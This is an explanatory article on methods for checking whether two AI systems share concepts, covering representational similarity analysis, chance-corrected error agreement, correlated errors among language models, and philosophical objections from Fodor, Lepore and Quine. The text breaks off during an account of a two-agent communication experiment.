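# Checking whether two AI systems share the same concepts

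## What it means for two AI systems to share a concept

When comparing AI systems, a concept is whatever lets a system group things of one kind, tell them apart from other things and reason about them. Checking whether two systems share a concept means comparing the internal states behind their answers to see how similarly those states are organised. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) call this similarity representational alignment, which they define as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. They trace the question back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out that two people see the same colour differently. Psychologists now study it by comparing people from different cultures, neuroscientists by comparing humans with monkeys, and machine-learning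 researchers by comparing artificial neural networks.

People who work with AI models have two practical reasons to care whether the models share concepts. First, interpretability researchers, who study how models work on the inside, put a great deal of effort into a single model and would like their findings to apply to the next one. They can expect this only if the next model has something corresponding to what they found. Second, shared concepts can make agreement between models weaker evidence. Suppose a hospital asks two models to read the same scan and both report a fracture. If the models organise scans in the same way, they are liable to make the same mistakes. The second report then adds less evidence than one from an independent model would, so the hospital may well prefer two models that organise scans differently.

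If two systems, A and B, both label a photograph "a penguin", their agreement shows only that they use the same word for one picture. It does not show whether B would also label a puffin "a penguin", whether B groups penguins with birds or with seals, or whether B used anything it has learned about penguins to produce the label. Testing B on more pictures would answer the first question, but answering the other two requires looking inside the systems.

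### Layers, activations and distances

*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) gives the standard description of an artificial neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. The input layer receives the input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output of that function is the unit's activation. The following layer does the same with these activations, and so on up to the output layer, which might have one unit for each animal name. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers.

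A training algorithm sets a network's weights by comparing the network's output with the right answer on many examples and adjusting each weight a little to reduce the error. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks can learn a task equally well and end up with very different weights. Comparing networks weight by weight is therefore nearly hopeless, even when they are the same size, so researchers compare activations instead.

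Suppose a hidden layer has just two units. One photograph of a penguin produces the activations 0.9 and 0.2, a second penguin produces 0.8 and 0.3, and a lorry produces 0.1 and 0.9. Each pair of numbers is the network's representation of that picture at that layer. If we plot each pair as a point, with one axis for each unit, the two penguins lie about 0.14 apart, and the lorry lies about 1.06 from the first penguin. The space containing these points is the layer's activation space. A layer with thousands of units has too many dimensions to draw, but distances are computed in the same way. In a network that has learned its task, inputs that call for the same answer tend to lie near one another in this space.

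### Three ways to match

In this vocabulary, "A and B share the concept of a penguin" combines three claims, each with its own kind of test.

Shared application means the systems apply the word to the same things. For example, both apply "penguin" to emperor penguins, penguin chicks and cartoon penguins, but not to puffins.

Shared relations means that the systems relate penguins to everything else in the same way. Two systems can apply the label "penguin" to the same things and still differ in these relations. Suppose A places penguins close to puffins and ostriches, while B, which was trained on penguins mostly in Antarctic photographs, places them close to seals. The difference would show only when someone asked about more than the label, such as which other animals lay eggs, and B might wrongly include seals.

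Shared role means that the representation contributes to behaviour in the same way in both systems. Suppose that A and B now agree on every distance as well. In A, later layers use the penguin representation to answer "can it fly?". B gets the answer from a caption printed under the photograph, and nothing later in the network depends on its penguin representation. Erasing the representation would change A's answer but not B's. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) define a representation as a pattern of brain activity that serves to convey information about some mental content, in the context of the brain's overall function. By that standard, B's pattern would not qualify as a representation. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, for any list of activations, so the role has to be tested separately.

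The stronger of these claims do not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a system that has never learned the word "penguin" could still arrange pictures of animals exactly as A does.

### Can positions in a space carry meaning?

The philosopher Paul Churchland is a well-known defender of the idea that relations matter to content. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley, 2012) says that a 1986 paper made him philosophy's ambassador for connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks. Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, restates the view for current language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, a 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. On this view, a trained layer is a map of the similarities and differences among the things the network deals with, and the map has one dimension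 for each unit in the layer. Concepts are dense regions of the map, and thinking is the transformation of one activation pattern into another. Brown regards the technical changes since the 1980s, including transformers, as mostly insignificant for the philosophy, because today's systems still consist of layers of units with weighted connections.

One of Churchland's favourite examples was a face-recognition network from Garrison Cottrell's group. Townsend describes its activation space as having one region for photographs of faces and another for other scenes. The face region was divided into male and female parts, with typical faces near the middle of each part and ambiguous faces along the border. The example is attractive because this geometry looks like a concept, with both good examples and borderline cases.

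In some of Churchland's early examples, each axis of the space stood for a property, so a point's content was its coordinates. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this view in their 1992 book *Holism*. They argued that we can't say your concept and mine occupy the same position unless we already know that your axes mean the same as mine, and sameness of meaning between people is what the theory set out to explain. Comparing real networks is even harder, because one may have 80 hidden units and another 25, and they may take in different inputs. Unit 7 in one has no counterpart in the other, so there seems to be no common space in which to compare positions.

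The answer came from Cottrell and Aarre Laakso, in a conference paper and then in a longer 2000 article that philosophers usually cite. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that the content of a point depends on its relations to other points, but deny that this makes comparison impossible. We can measure the distances between points within each network and then compare those distances, without matching the axes. This works even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and shifting, rotating or mirroring a whole space doesn't change the distances within it. Churchland adopted this approach in 1998 and revised his account to attribute content to a point's location relative to the others.

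### The colour networks

To show that the method worked, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples came as readings of reflected light at a series of wavelengths. The researchers wanted different "species", creatures with different sense organs, so they fed the same samples to the networks in four encodings:

- The "real" encoding gave twelve readings for each sample as decimals between 0 and 1.
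- The "binary" encoding wrote each of the twelve readings as eight zeros and ones, which made 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units as a bump centred on its value.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the light altogether and gave only the sample's number in the list, as three digits. The list ran in order of colour, so even this number carried some information about the answer.

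For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They recorded the hidden activations for every sample and computed the distance between every pair of samples (196,251 distances per network for 627 samples). They then correlated each network's list of distances with every other network's. A correlation of 1 means the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

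Networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.87, and networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 for every combination of real, binary and gaussian encodings. Correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

A second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one unit to ten, using only the sequential encoding and a fuller version of the real one with all 61 readings. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Networks of different sizes with three or more units agreed closely, with a mean correlation of 0.934 for each encoding. The correlation between hidden distances and input distances averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers were not simply copying their inputs. Townsend later reran all the experiments from the 2000 article and obtained similar results.

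The result is strong for networks of different sizes, at least for small networks on a simple task, but weaker than Laakso and Cottrell's discussion suggests for networks with different senses, meaning different input encodings. They also correlated the raw encodings with one another and found that the real and gaussian inputs had almost identical patterns of distances before any training (a correlation near 1), while the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Three of the four encodings were therefore rather similar from the start. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and in the second experiment its networks correlated with the real-encoding networks at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it by training the networks for longer. All the networks were also trained on the same five labels, which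 gave them shared application, and some of the agreement in relations must come from that.

Even so, the experiments show that networks with different units can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism draws the same conclusion, but adds that the larger project of basing a theory of meaning on similarity still faces severe obstacles.

### Same distances, different contents

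Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that Churchland confuses two kinds of space. The axes of a neural space are neurons, and a position in it records how active each neuron is, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties such as hard or soft, and a position in it records what somebody takes a thing to be like. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces. Fodor and Lepore argue that a match between neural spaces implies nothing about a match in content without a further argument, and that Churchland gave none. In their view, he was really addressing how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They find that question interesting but separate from the one about meaning, and they argue that his answer to it fails too.

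Two AI systems could arrange the same inputs similarly while carrying different information. Suppose that A and B see the same hundred photographs, in which the penguins all stand on ice, the camels on sand and the parrots among leaves. A arranges the photographs by animal and B by background. The distances between photographs in A could match those in B almost perfectly, even though A's layer carries information about penguins and B's about ice. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues think that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism from such similarity could explain contradictory findings in comparisons between primate vision and deep networks.

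An example from Fodor and Lepore shows another gap. Two people place rocks identically on the scales hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, but one of them also has a scale for how animate a thing is, and believes that rocks are much livelier than turtles. Their perfect match on the three common scales doesn't settle whether they share the concept of a rock. A comparison covers only the relations that somebody thought to include, and a new kind of input can always break an agreement that held so far.

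The standard might instead be so strict that no two individuals ever share a concept. If a concept's content depends on all its relations, any difference in background knowledge counts against a match. Fodor and Lepore imagine one person who knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara, and ask how much difference of this kind the theory can allow. The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón pressed this objection in 2003, calling it the collateral information challenge. In the encyclopedia's version, two people know such different things about their grandmothers that their activation patterns for "grandmother" would have to lie far apart, although both plainly have the concept.

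Nobody has settled what it means for two AI systems to share a concept, but a practical check doesn't require an answer. Fodor and Lepore want a notion of content that assigns truth conditions to sentences, and they are probably right that similarity can't provide one. Being comatose is quite similar to being dead, but a comatose man is not dead. Someone comparing two image classifiers needs far less, but they still have to recognize that similarity always holds in some respect and to some degree. The claim that two systems share a concept is therefore incomplete until it specifies the inputs, the relations and the purpose of the comparison.

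### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists also faced the problem of mismatched units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computer models against recordings of brain activity, but had no obvious way to match a model's units to recording channels. Their method, RSA, uses the same idea as the colour experiments. Researchers show both systems the same inputs, compute the distance between the representations of each pair of inputs within each system, and then compare the two lists of distances. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes the table of pairwise distances as a hub, because any two things that yield such a table can be compared: one person with another, a human with a monkey, or a brain region with a pattern of behaviour, such as which items people confuse.

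A common version of the comparison uses only the order of the distances, from the closest pair to the furthest. A score of 1 means both systems put all the pairs in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and a negative score means the orders tend to be opposite. The table gives invented distances for four pictures in three systems.

| Pair of pictures | System A | System B | System C |
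|---|---|---|---|
| penguin and puffin | 2 | 0.3 | 6 |
| penguin and seal | 5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| puffin and seal | 6 | 0.7 | 5 |
| seal and lorry | 8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| penguin and lorry | 9 | 1.3 | 9 |
| puffin and lorry | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |

A and B use different scales but rank the six pairs in the same order, so they score 1. C puts the penguin beside the seal instead of the puffin, so A and C differ over which animal is closest to the penguin. C's score against A is still about 0.83, because both systems place the lorry far from all the animals, and those three easy pairs keep the score high.

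Townsend found something similar in real networks trained to recognise the people in two collections of face photographs. All the networks identified between 91 and 99 per cent of withheld photographs correctly. For networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the average correlation of distances over all photographs was 0.83 on one collection and 0.74 on the other. When Townsend averaged each person's photographs into a typical point and correlated only the distances between those points, the figure fell to 0.07 on both collections. These networks gave mostly the same identifications but had almost nothing in common in which people they placed close together. The high overall correlations probably arise because any accurate network places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. In networks with 80 hidden units, the correlations for distances between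 typical points were much higher, at 0.81 and 0.82, although the correlations over all photographs had risen only to 0.94 and 0.88.

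## Comparing what the two systems say about the same inputs

The colour and face experiments relied on hidden activations, which the companies behind many AI models do not release. Comparing descriptions requires only outputs. A description is any output about an input, such as a label, a caption or a judgement about which things are alike. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that if two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step from activations to answer explains the whole difference. Matching outputs don't show that the representations match, so disagreement reveals more about the representations than agreement does.

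The check involves giving both systems the same inputs and instructions, scoring how often their answers match, and comparing that rate with the rate expected by chance. Each question should go to each system at least twice, because a system that often contradicts itself can't agree closely with anything else. The options should appear in a different order the second time, because two systems that both prefer the first option will agree for a reason unrelated to the input. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models acting as judges can favour options in certain positions.

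### Four ways to ask

Comparing the labels two systems give to the same inputs tests whether they apply a concept to the same things. Both systems should choose from the same list of labels, because otherwise one might answer "bird" and the other "penguin" for the same input, which would look like a disagreement. The inputs need to include doubtful cases, such as toy penguins, chicks and puffins, because two systems can agree on every ordinary penguin and still disagree about what else counts as one.

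When a system writes a free description, such as a caption, it also chooses what to mention. If B mentions ice in nearly every caption of a penguin and A hardly ever does, B may be relying on the background. Omissions are harder to interpret. For example, we can't tell from a caption that leaves out flight whether the system takes penguins to be flightless.

Lists of properties get around this problem in two steps. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), the psychologists Marti, Wu and colleagues asked eight people to list ten adjectives for each of ten animals, and another eight to do the same for ten American politicians. They kept the adjectives that came up more than once and merged synonyms. Then they asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about every adjective on the resulting list, such as "Is a finch smart?". To compare two AI systems, a researcher could likewise pool the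 properties that either system lists for penguins, then ask both systems about every property in the pool. If one system's concept of a penguin includes giving birth to live young, its answers would show this. But as Marti and colleagues acknowledge, people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may differ about the word "graceful" rather than about seals. A system can also list the right properties for penguins and still apply the word "penguin" to the wrong animals.

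Triplet questions test whether two systems see the same relations between items. In the odd-one-out version, the system is given three items and picks the one that doesn't belong, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Given a penguin, a puffin and a seal, a system that groups penguins with birds will pick the seal, and one that groups them with Antarctic animals will pick the puffin. Another version names one item as the anchor and asks which of the other two is closer to it. Guessing matches a given answer a third of the time in the first version and half the time in the second. Choosing between options avoids a problem with similarity ratings from 1 to 10, which is that one rater's 7 may be another's 5. The drawback is that the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of items. Ten animals produce 120 odd-one-out triplets, and 1,000 produce about 166 million,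 so large studies have to use a sample.

### Stated choices and internal representations

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in two ways, using 2,539 word triplets. Each triplet has an anchor and two options. At least 17 people chose between the options for each triplet, and the majority's choice served as the standard. To get a model's stated choice, they prompted it with the question. To get the choice implied by its representations, they recorded each word's representation at a given layer and took the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

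They tested the representations of 32 models from six families, and asked the 15 models that had extra training in following instructions to state their choices. The table shows how often models from two of the families matched the human majority. Size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Size | Representations | Stated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 44% |
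| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 | 78% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 79% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 80% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 | 81% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

The representations of even the smallest models agreed with the majority about as often as the average person did, which was 82 per cent of the time, and size made no consistent difference. The models' stated choices improved greatly with size, from roughly the level of a coin toss to the level of the representations. Four models from another family, OpenELM, never gave a valid answer, although their representations matched the majority on 77 to 81 per cent of triplets. So a system can do badly on triplets because it can't handle the question, even when its representations contain the relation.

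The comparison favours the representations somewhat, because the researchers used the human answers to pick each model's best layer and reported the score for that layer. They also scored stated choices and representations against the majority rather than against each other. With two options, two sets of choices that each match the majority on 80 per cent of triplets may match each other on only 60 per cent. Equal scores in the table therefore don't show that a model's stated choices follow its representations. None of the models had more than nine billion parameters, so we don't know from this study whether the pattern continues in today's much larger models.

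The paper's title comes from a triplet in which the anchor was "cat" and the options were "rat" and "meow". Most people chose "meow", but in every model without instruction training, the representation of "cat" was closer to that of "rat". I see no reason to call either answer wrong, because the question didn't specify what kind of similarity mattered.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate systems will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose A and B each label 90 of 100 images correctly and make their errors independently. They will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so we expect them to be right or wrong together on 82 images. If they are actually right or wrong together on 94, they have 12 more matches than expected, out of a possible 18 more. The chance-corrected score is

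(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

A score of 1 means the systems are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means they match as often as independent systems would, and a negative score means they match less often than that.

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960 and usually measures agreement between people who rate the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong, and called the result error consistency. The study compared people with image-recognition networks on the same pictures, some of which showed an object with the texture of a different one. On those pictures, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average, while people and ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.07. The networks agreed much more with one another. The highest score in the study was 0.79, for two networks of different designs,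 with 18 and 121 layers.

Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. Their example is two sorting programs that work differently but always return the same list.

A more immediate weakness of the worked example is that the score depends on very few of its 100 images. Each system gets ten images wrong, and 94 matches means that seven of those images are the same for both. If only six were the same, the systems would have matched on 92 images and scored 0.56. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, simulated this kind of noise and found that the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend using at least 1,000 images, hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent and no higher than 90.

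Researchers find the interval for a real comparison by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of the same size at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores gives the interval. When Klein and colleagues applied this to a later study of 52 image models, people still agreed with one another more than the models agreed with people. But each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, so the order of the models meant much less than it appeared to.

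If two systems, A and B, are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.67 is the score we would expect if B copied A on two thirds of the images and answered independently on the rest. This interpretation doesn't carry over as well to systems with different accuracies. If one system gets 95 of 100 images right and the other gets 75, they can match on at most 80, so their kappa can't exceed 0.27 however similar they are in other ways.

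### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency counts A and B as matching whenever both are wrong, even if A calls the penguin a seal and B calls it a puffin. That discards useful evidence, because the wrong answers show what each system confuses penguins with.

Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure that Goel and colleagues designed for multiple-choice questions, keeps this evidence. For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that A and B give to each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the chance that A and B would agree if each drew an answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement.

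The expected agreement comes from two imaginary models that are independent but equally good at the task. Let a and b be the average probabilities that A and B give to the correct option, and let m be the number of options per question. The independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so their expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1).

The last step is the same as before: subtract the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divide by 1 minus the expected agreement.

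Suppose each of the 100 images has four options, and A and B always put all their probability on one option. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If A and B choose the same wrong option on all seven shared errors, the observed agreement is 0.94 and the score is 0.68. If they never choose the same wrong option, the observed agreement is 0.87 and the score is 0.30. Error consistency is 0.67 in both cases.

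Using probabilities also prevents near-ties from counting as complete disagreements. If A gives two options 49 and 51 per cent and B gives them 51 and 49, their top answers differ although their probabilities are almost identical. Under CAPA, their observed agreement is about 0.5 instead of 0. But uncertain models can't get a high score, and even a model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it is certain of every answer.

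### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent across 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent for random wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, but a match that close is hard to explain without some connection.

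Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after controlling for whether the models had the same developer or architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models using CAPA, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

Studies suggest that choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors, so it is better to measure independence than to infer it from the models' names. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Between leading models and models with public weights, the correlation was only 0.07. In a fact-checking experiment,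 *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

Overlapping errors limit what we gain by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Scores for pairs of models can also understate how much errors overlap in a larger group. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted.

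Shared errors need not come from shared concepts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models' errors on four sets of estimation questions. It lists similar training text, quirks of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. Mistakes in the key are particularly misleading, because if the key calls a penguin a seal, two models that correctly answer "penguin" appear to share an error. An audit in that study flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them made little difference to the models' shared errors. Anyone running a comparison should still recheck the questions on which most systems give the same "wrong" answer.

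The way a study defines an error matters too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three language models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Suppose two forecasters each give an event a sensible 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen. Both are off by the same amount, even though neither reasoned badly. Some of the 0.77 correlation would therefore appear between any two well-informed forecasters. The figure for people also comes from other research, so I would not take the gap between models and people at face value.

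### The retrieval test

Free descriptions can't be marked against a fixed set of correct answers, and similar wording is a poor measure of similar meaning. "A seal chases a penguin" and "a penguin chases a seal" contain the same words but describe different scenes. "An emperor penguin with its chick" and "two flightless birds, one of them young" share almost no words but could describe the same photograph. A score that uses a language model to compare meanings should do better, but Goel and colleagues warn that both kinds of score are sensitive to syntax and style. Two models that write in the same style could score as similar whatever they describe.

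A better approach is to test whether B can use A's description:

1. Show A a picture and record its description.
2. Give B the description and 20 candidate pictures in random order, including the original.
3. Ask B to pick the original, and repeat with many other pictures.
4. Swap the roles of A and B.

B would pick the right picture 5 per cent of the time by guessing. In 100 rounds, guessing would produce ten or more correct picks only about 3 per cent of the time.

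B might do well without using the descriptions, for instance if the originals are sharper than the other candidates. A control test uses mismatched descriptions, which A wrote for pictures outside the set of 20. B should now pick the original only about 5 per cent of the time. If it still does much better than that, it is using something other than the description to identify the original. Testing B on its own descriptions is also useful. If B can't find pictures from those, its failure with A's descriptions is only weak evidence that the two systems differ.

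The choice of candidate pictures determines how much the test can show. If the original is the only penguin among the 20 pictures, the word "penguin" is enough to identify it, and the test shows no more than comparing labels would. If there are four penguins, the word alone gives B a 25 per cent chance of picking the original, and B needs the rest of the description to do better. Even a high score shows only that the description helped B find the picture, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement.

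A related game can show which concepts cause the trouble. In Corona, Alaniz and Akata's *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (2019), a speaker named one attribute of a picture, such as "black wing", and a listener had to pick out that picture from a pair. Each listener was simulated and had a poor grasp of some attributes. If the two pictures did not differ enough in such an attribute, the listener guessed. The speaker kept track of which attributes led to correct choices, and the best speakers identified a new listener's weak attributes within 20 games. Because Corona and colleagues built these weaknesses in, the experiment shows that the game can find them but not how common they are in real systems. A real system might also choose the wrong picture because it misunderstood the game or the wording, which the simulated listeners could not do.

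### How many concepts of a penguin do people have?

People often differ over common words, so it is problematic to say that two AI systems share a concept if they agree as well as two people do. Marti and colleagues measured how much people differ in an experiment with 1,799 people, half of whom judged animals and half politicians. Each person received one target, such as "penguin", and saw every possible pair of the other nine animals or politicians, 36 pairs in all. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target. Everyone answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time on average.

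The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar patterns of answers, and treated each group as one version of the concept. The algorithm determines the number of groups from the data. It favours a small number, but adds another group when people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain.

A sample of people will miss some of the rarer versions of a concept, so Marti and colleagues borrowed an estimator from ecology. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they catch. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more that they haven't seen. In its basic form, the estimator squares the number of species seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number of species observed. Suppose a sample contains eight versions of "penguin", of which four belong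 to one person each and two belong to two people each. The estimated number of unseen versions is 4² / (2 × 2) = 4, for a total of 12. Marti and colleagues used a refined form of this calculation and concluded that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 versions.

Two people chosen at random had about a 14 to 70 per cent chance of sharing the same version of the concept, depending on the animal. Celeste Kidd, the senior author, gave a figure of around 12 per cent for penguins in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, slightly below the paper's range. Eight equally common versions would give about the same figure. The experiment with lists of properties found a similar number of groups. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences and tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the real figure was.

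The 12 per cent figure depends on the method. More questions could split the groups further and lower it. But people may have remembered their first answers when they saw a question again, which would make them look more consistent than they are and lead the algorithm to find too many groups. People in different groups also still have a lot in common, and Scientific American points out that nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses.

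If the finding is roughly right, agreeing as well as two people do is a low standard for shared relations, because two systems could meet it and still have measurably different concepts. A majority vote is also an unreliable standard, because the majority's answers may not match any one person's. For example, if three people answer three questions yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, the majority answer to each question is yes, but nobody answered yes to all three. A model that departs from the majority in *Cat, Rat, Meow* may therefore be as close to some people as they are to one another. Reporting the two AI systems' agreement alongside the full range of agreement between pairs of people on the same questions would be more informative.

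Marti and colleagues tested only people, but AI systems could answer the same questions. Two systems are too few to form groups, so a researcher would add them to the human sample and check whether the algorithm puts them in the same group. Repeated runs of one model should not count as separate participants, because they show only how consistent that model is.

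## Why matching descriptions can hide different concepts

Suppose A and B pass all of these tests. They label 100 photographs identically, list the same properties of penguins and find the right pictures from each other's captions. It is tempting to conclude that they share the concept of a penguin, but the argument needs three premises:

1. A and B describe the tested inputs alike.
2. They would also describe other inputs alike, and agree in other tasks that use the concept.
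3. Two systems that agree this widely must have the same concept.

The tests establish only premise 1. Premise 2 is a prediction, which further tests can support or refute. Premise 3 depends on what a concept is, so more descriptions can't settle it.

### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To check it, the linguist points at various things and asks "Gavagai?" Speakers say yes to rabbits and no to everything else.

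If speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word could mean a rabbit, attached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, because all three are present each time. Pointing can't separate these readings, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. A linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local word for "same". Quine argued that this word could be translated differently to fit each reading of "gavagai".

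He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, and many philosophers reject this conclusion. We need only the weaker point that a finite record of agreement fits more than one translation. For example, if every penguin in the 100 photographs stands upright, B might apply "penguin" to any upright black-and-white bird. If ten other kinds of picture remain untested, a system could answer yes or no to them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all consistent with the record. Most of these would be very odd ways to use a word, and training presumably makes them unlikely, so agreement is still some evidence of a shared concept.

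More pictures can rule out the "upright bird" interpretation, but not Quine's rival translations, under which the answer is the same for every picture. A researcher with access to a model's activations has more evidence than Quine's linguist, though Quine thought that even complete knowledge of the physical facts would not settle the translation.

### How much agreement is worth

How far agreement should change our minds depends on how likely it would be if the concepts were different. Bayes' rule expresses this as a multiplication:

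odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of agreement if the concepts are the same ÷ chance of agreement if they differ).

Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that systems A and B share the concept of a penguin. Because they learned from much the same text, they might have a 90 per cent chance of giving the same answer to "What is a penguin?" even if their concepts differ. If they share the concept, that chance might be 99 per cent. Matching answers would then multiply the odds that they share it by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, which raises the probability only from 50 to 52 per cent.

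Now suppose we ask about a penguin in a car park. Systems that share the concept would agree 99 per cent of the time, and systems with different concepts would agree only 20 per cent of the time. If we start from even odds that the two systems share the concept, their agreement raises the odds to 0.99 / 0.20 = 4.95 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent.

Ten agreements on easy questions, at 1.1 to 1 each, would raise the probability that the concepts are the same from 50 to 72 per cent if the answers were independent. Answers that come from the same text are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Two independent agreements on questions like the one about the car park would raise the probability to 96 per cent. A single disagreement on an easy question lowers it from 50 to 9 per cent, because the chance of disagreement is 1 per cent if the concepts are the same and 10 per cent if they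 differ. Easy questions are therefore poor for confirming that two systems share a concept but fairly good for finding out that they don't, provided the systems understand the question and use words in the same way.

Chance-corrected scores don't remove the effect of shared text, because they subtract only the agreement expected of independent systems.

These probabilities are invented, but there is evidence that language models agree easily. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments on how people list the properties of abstract concepts, using 21 language models in place of the people. The models mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people did, and abstract properties more often. Their lists correlated very poorly with people's but well with one another's, whatever the model's family or size. We should therefore expect almost any two models' lists to match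 closely. The models may share concepts that people lack, or only ways of writing, and we can't tell which from the lists alone.

Two models that both favour probable sentences will also tend to agree on them, even when those sentences are wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one.

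### Two agents that could talk about noise

Two systems can communicate successfully without the concept that an observer would credit them with, as *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) shows. The experiment trained two small networks, a Sender and a Receiver, to play a picture game. Both received the same two photographs from different categories, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The Sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 initially meaningless symbols. The Receiver got the photographs in random order and had to pick the target. Training rewarded both networks whenever the Receiver was right.

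The networks received each photograph as 4,096 numbers, which an existing image-recognition network had computed from the pixels. Image-recognition networks tend to give similar numbers to pictures of the same kind of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the Sender and Receiver to preserve these similarities, because doing so would have helped them tell the categories apart.

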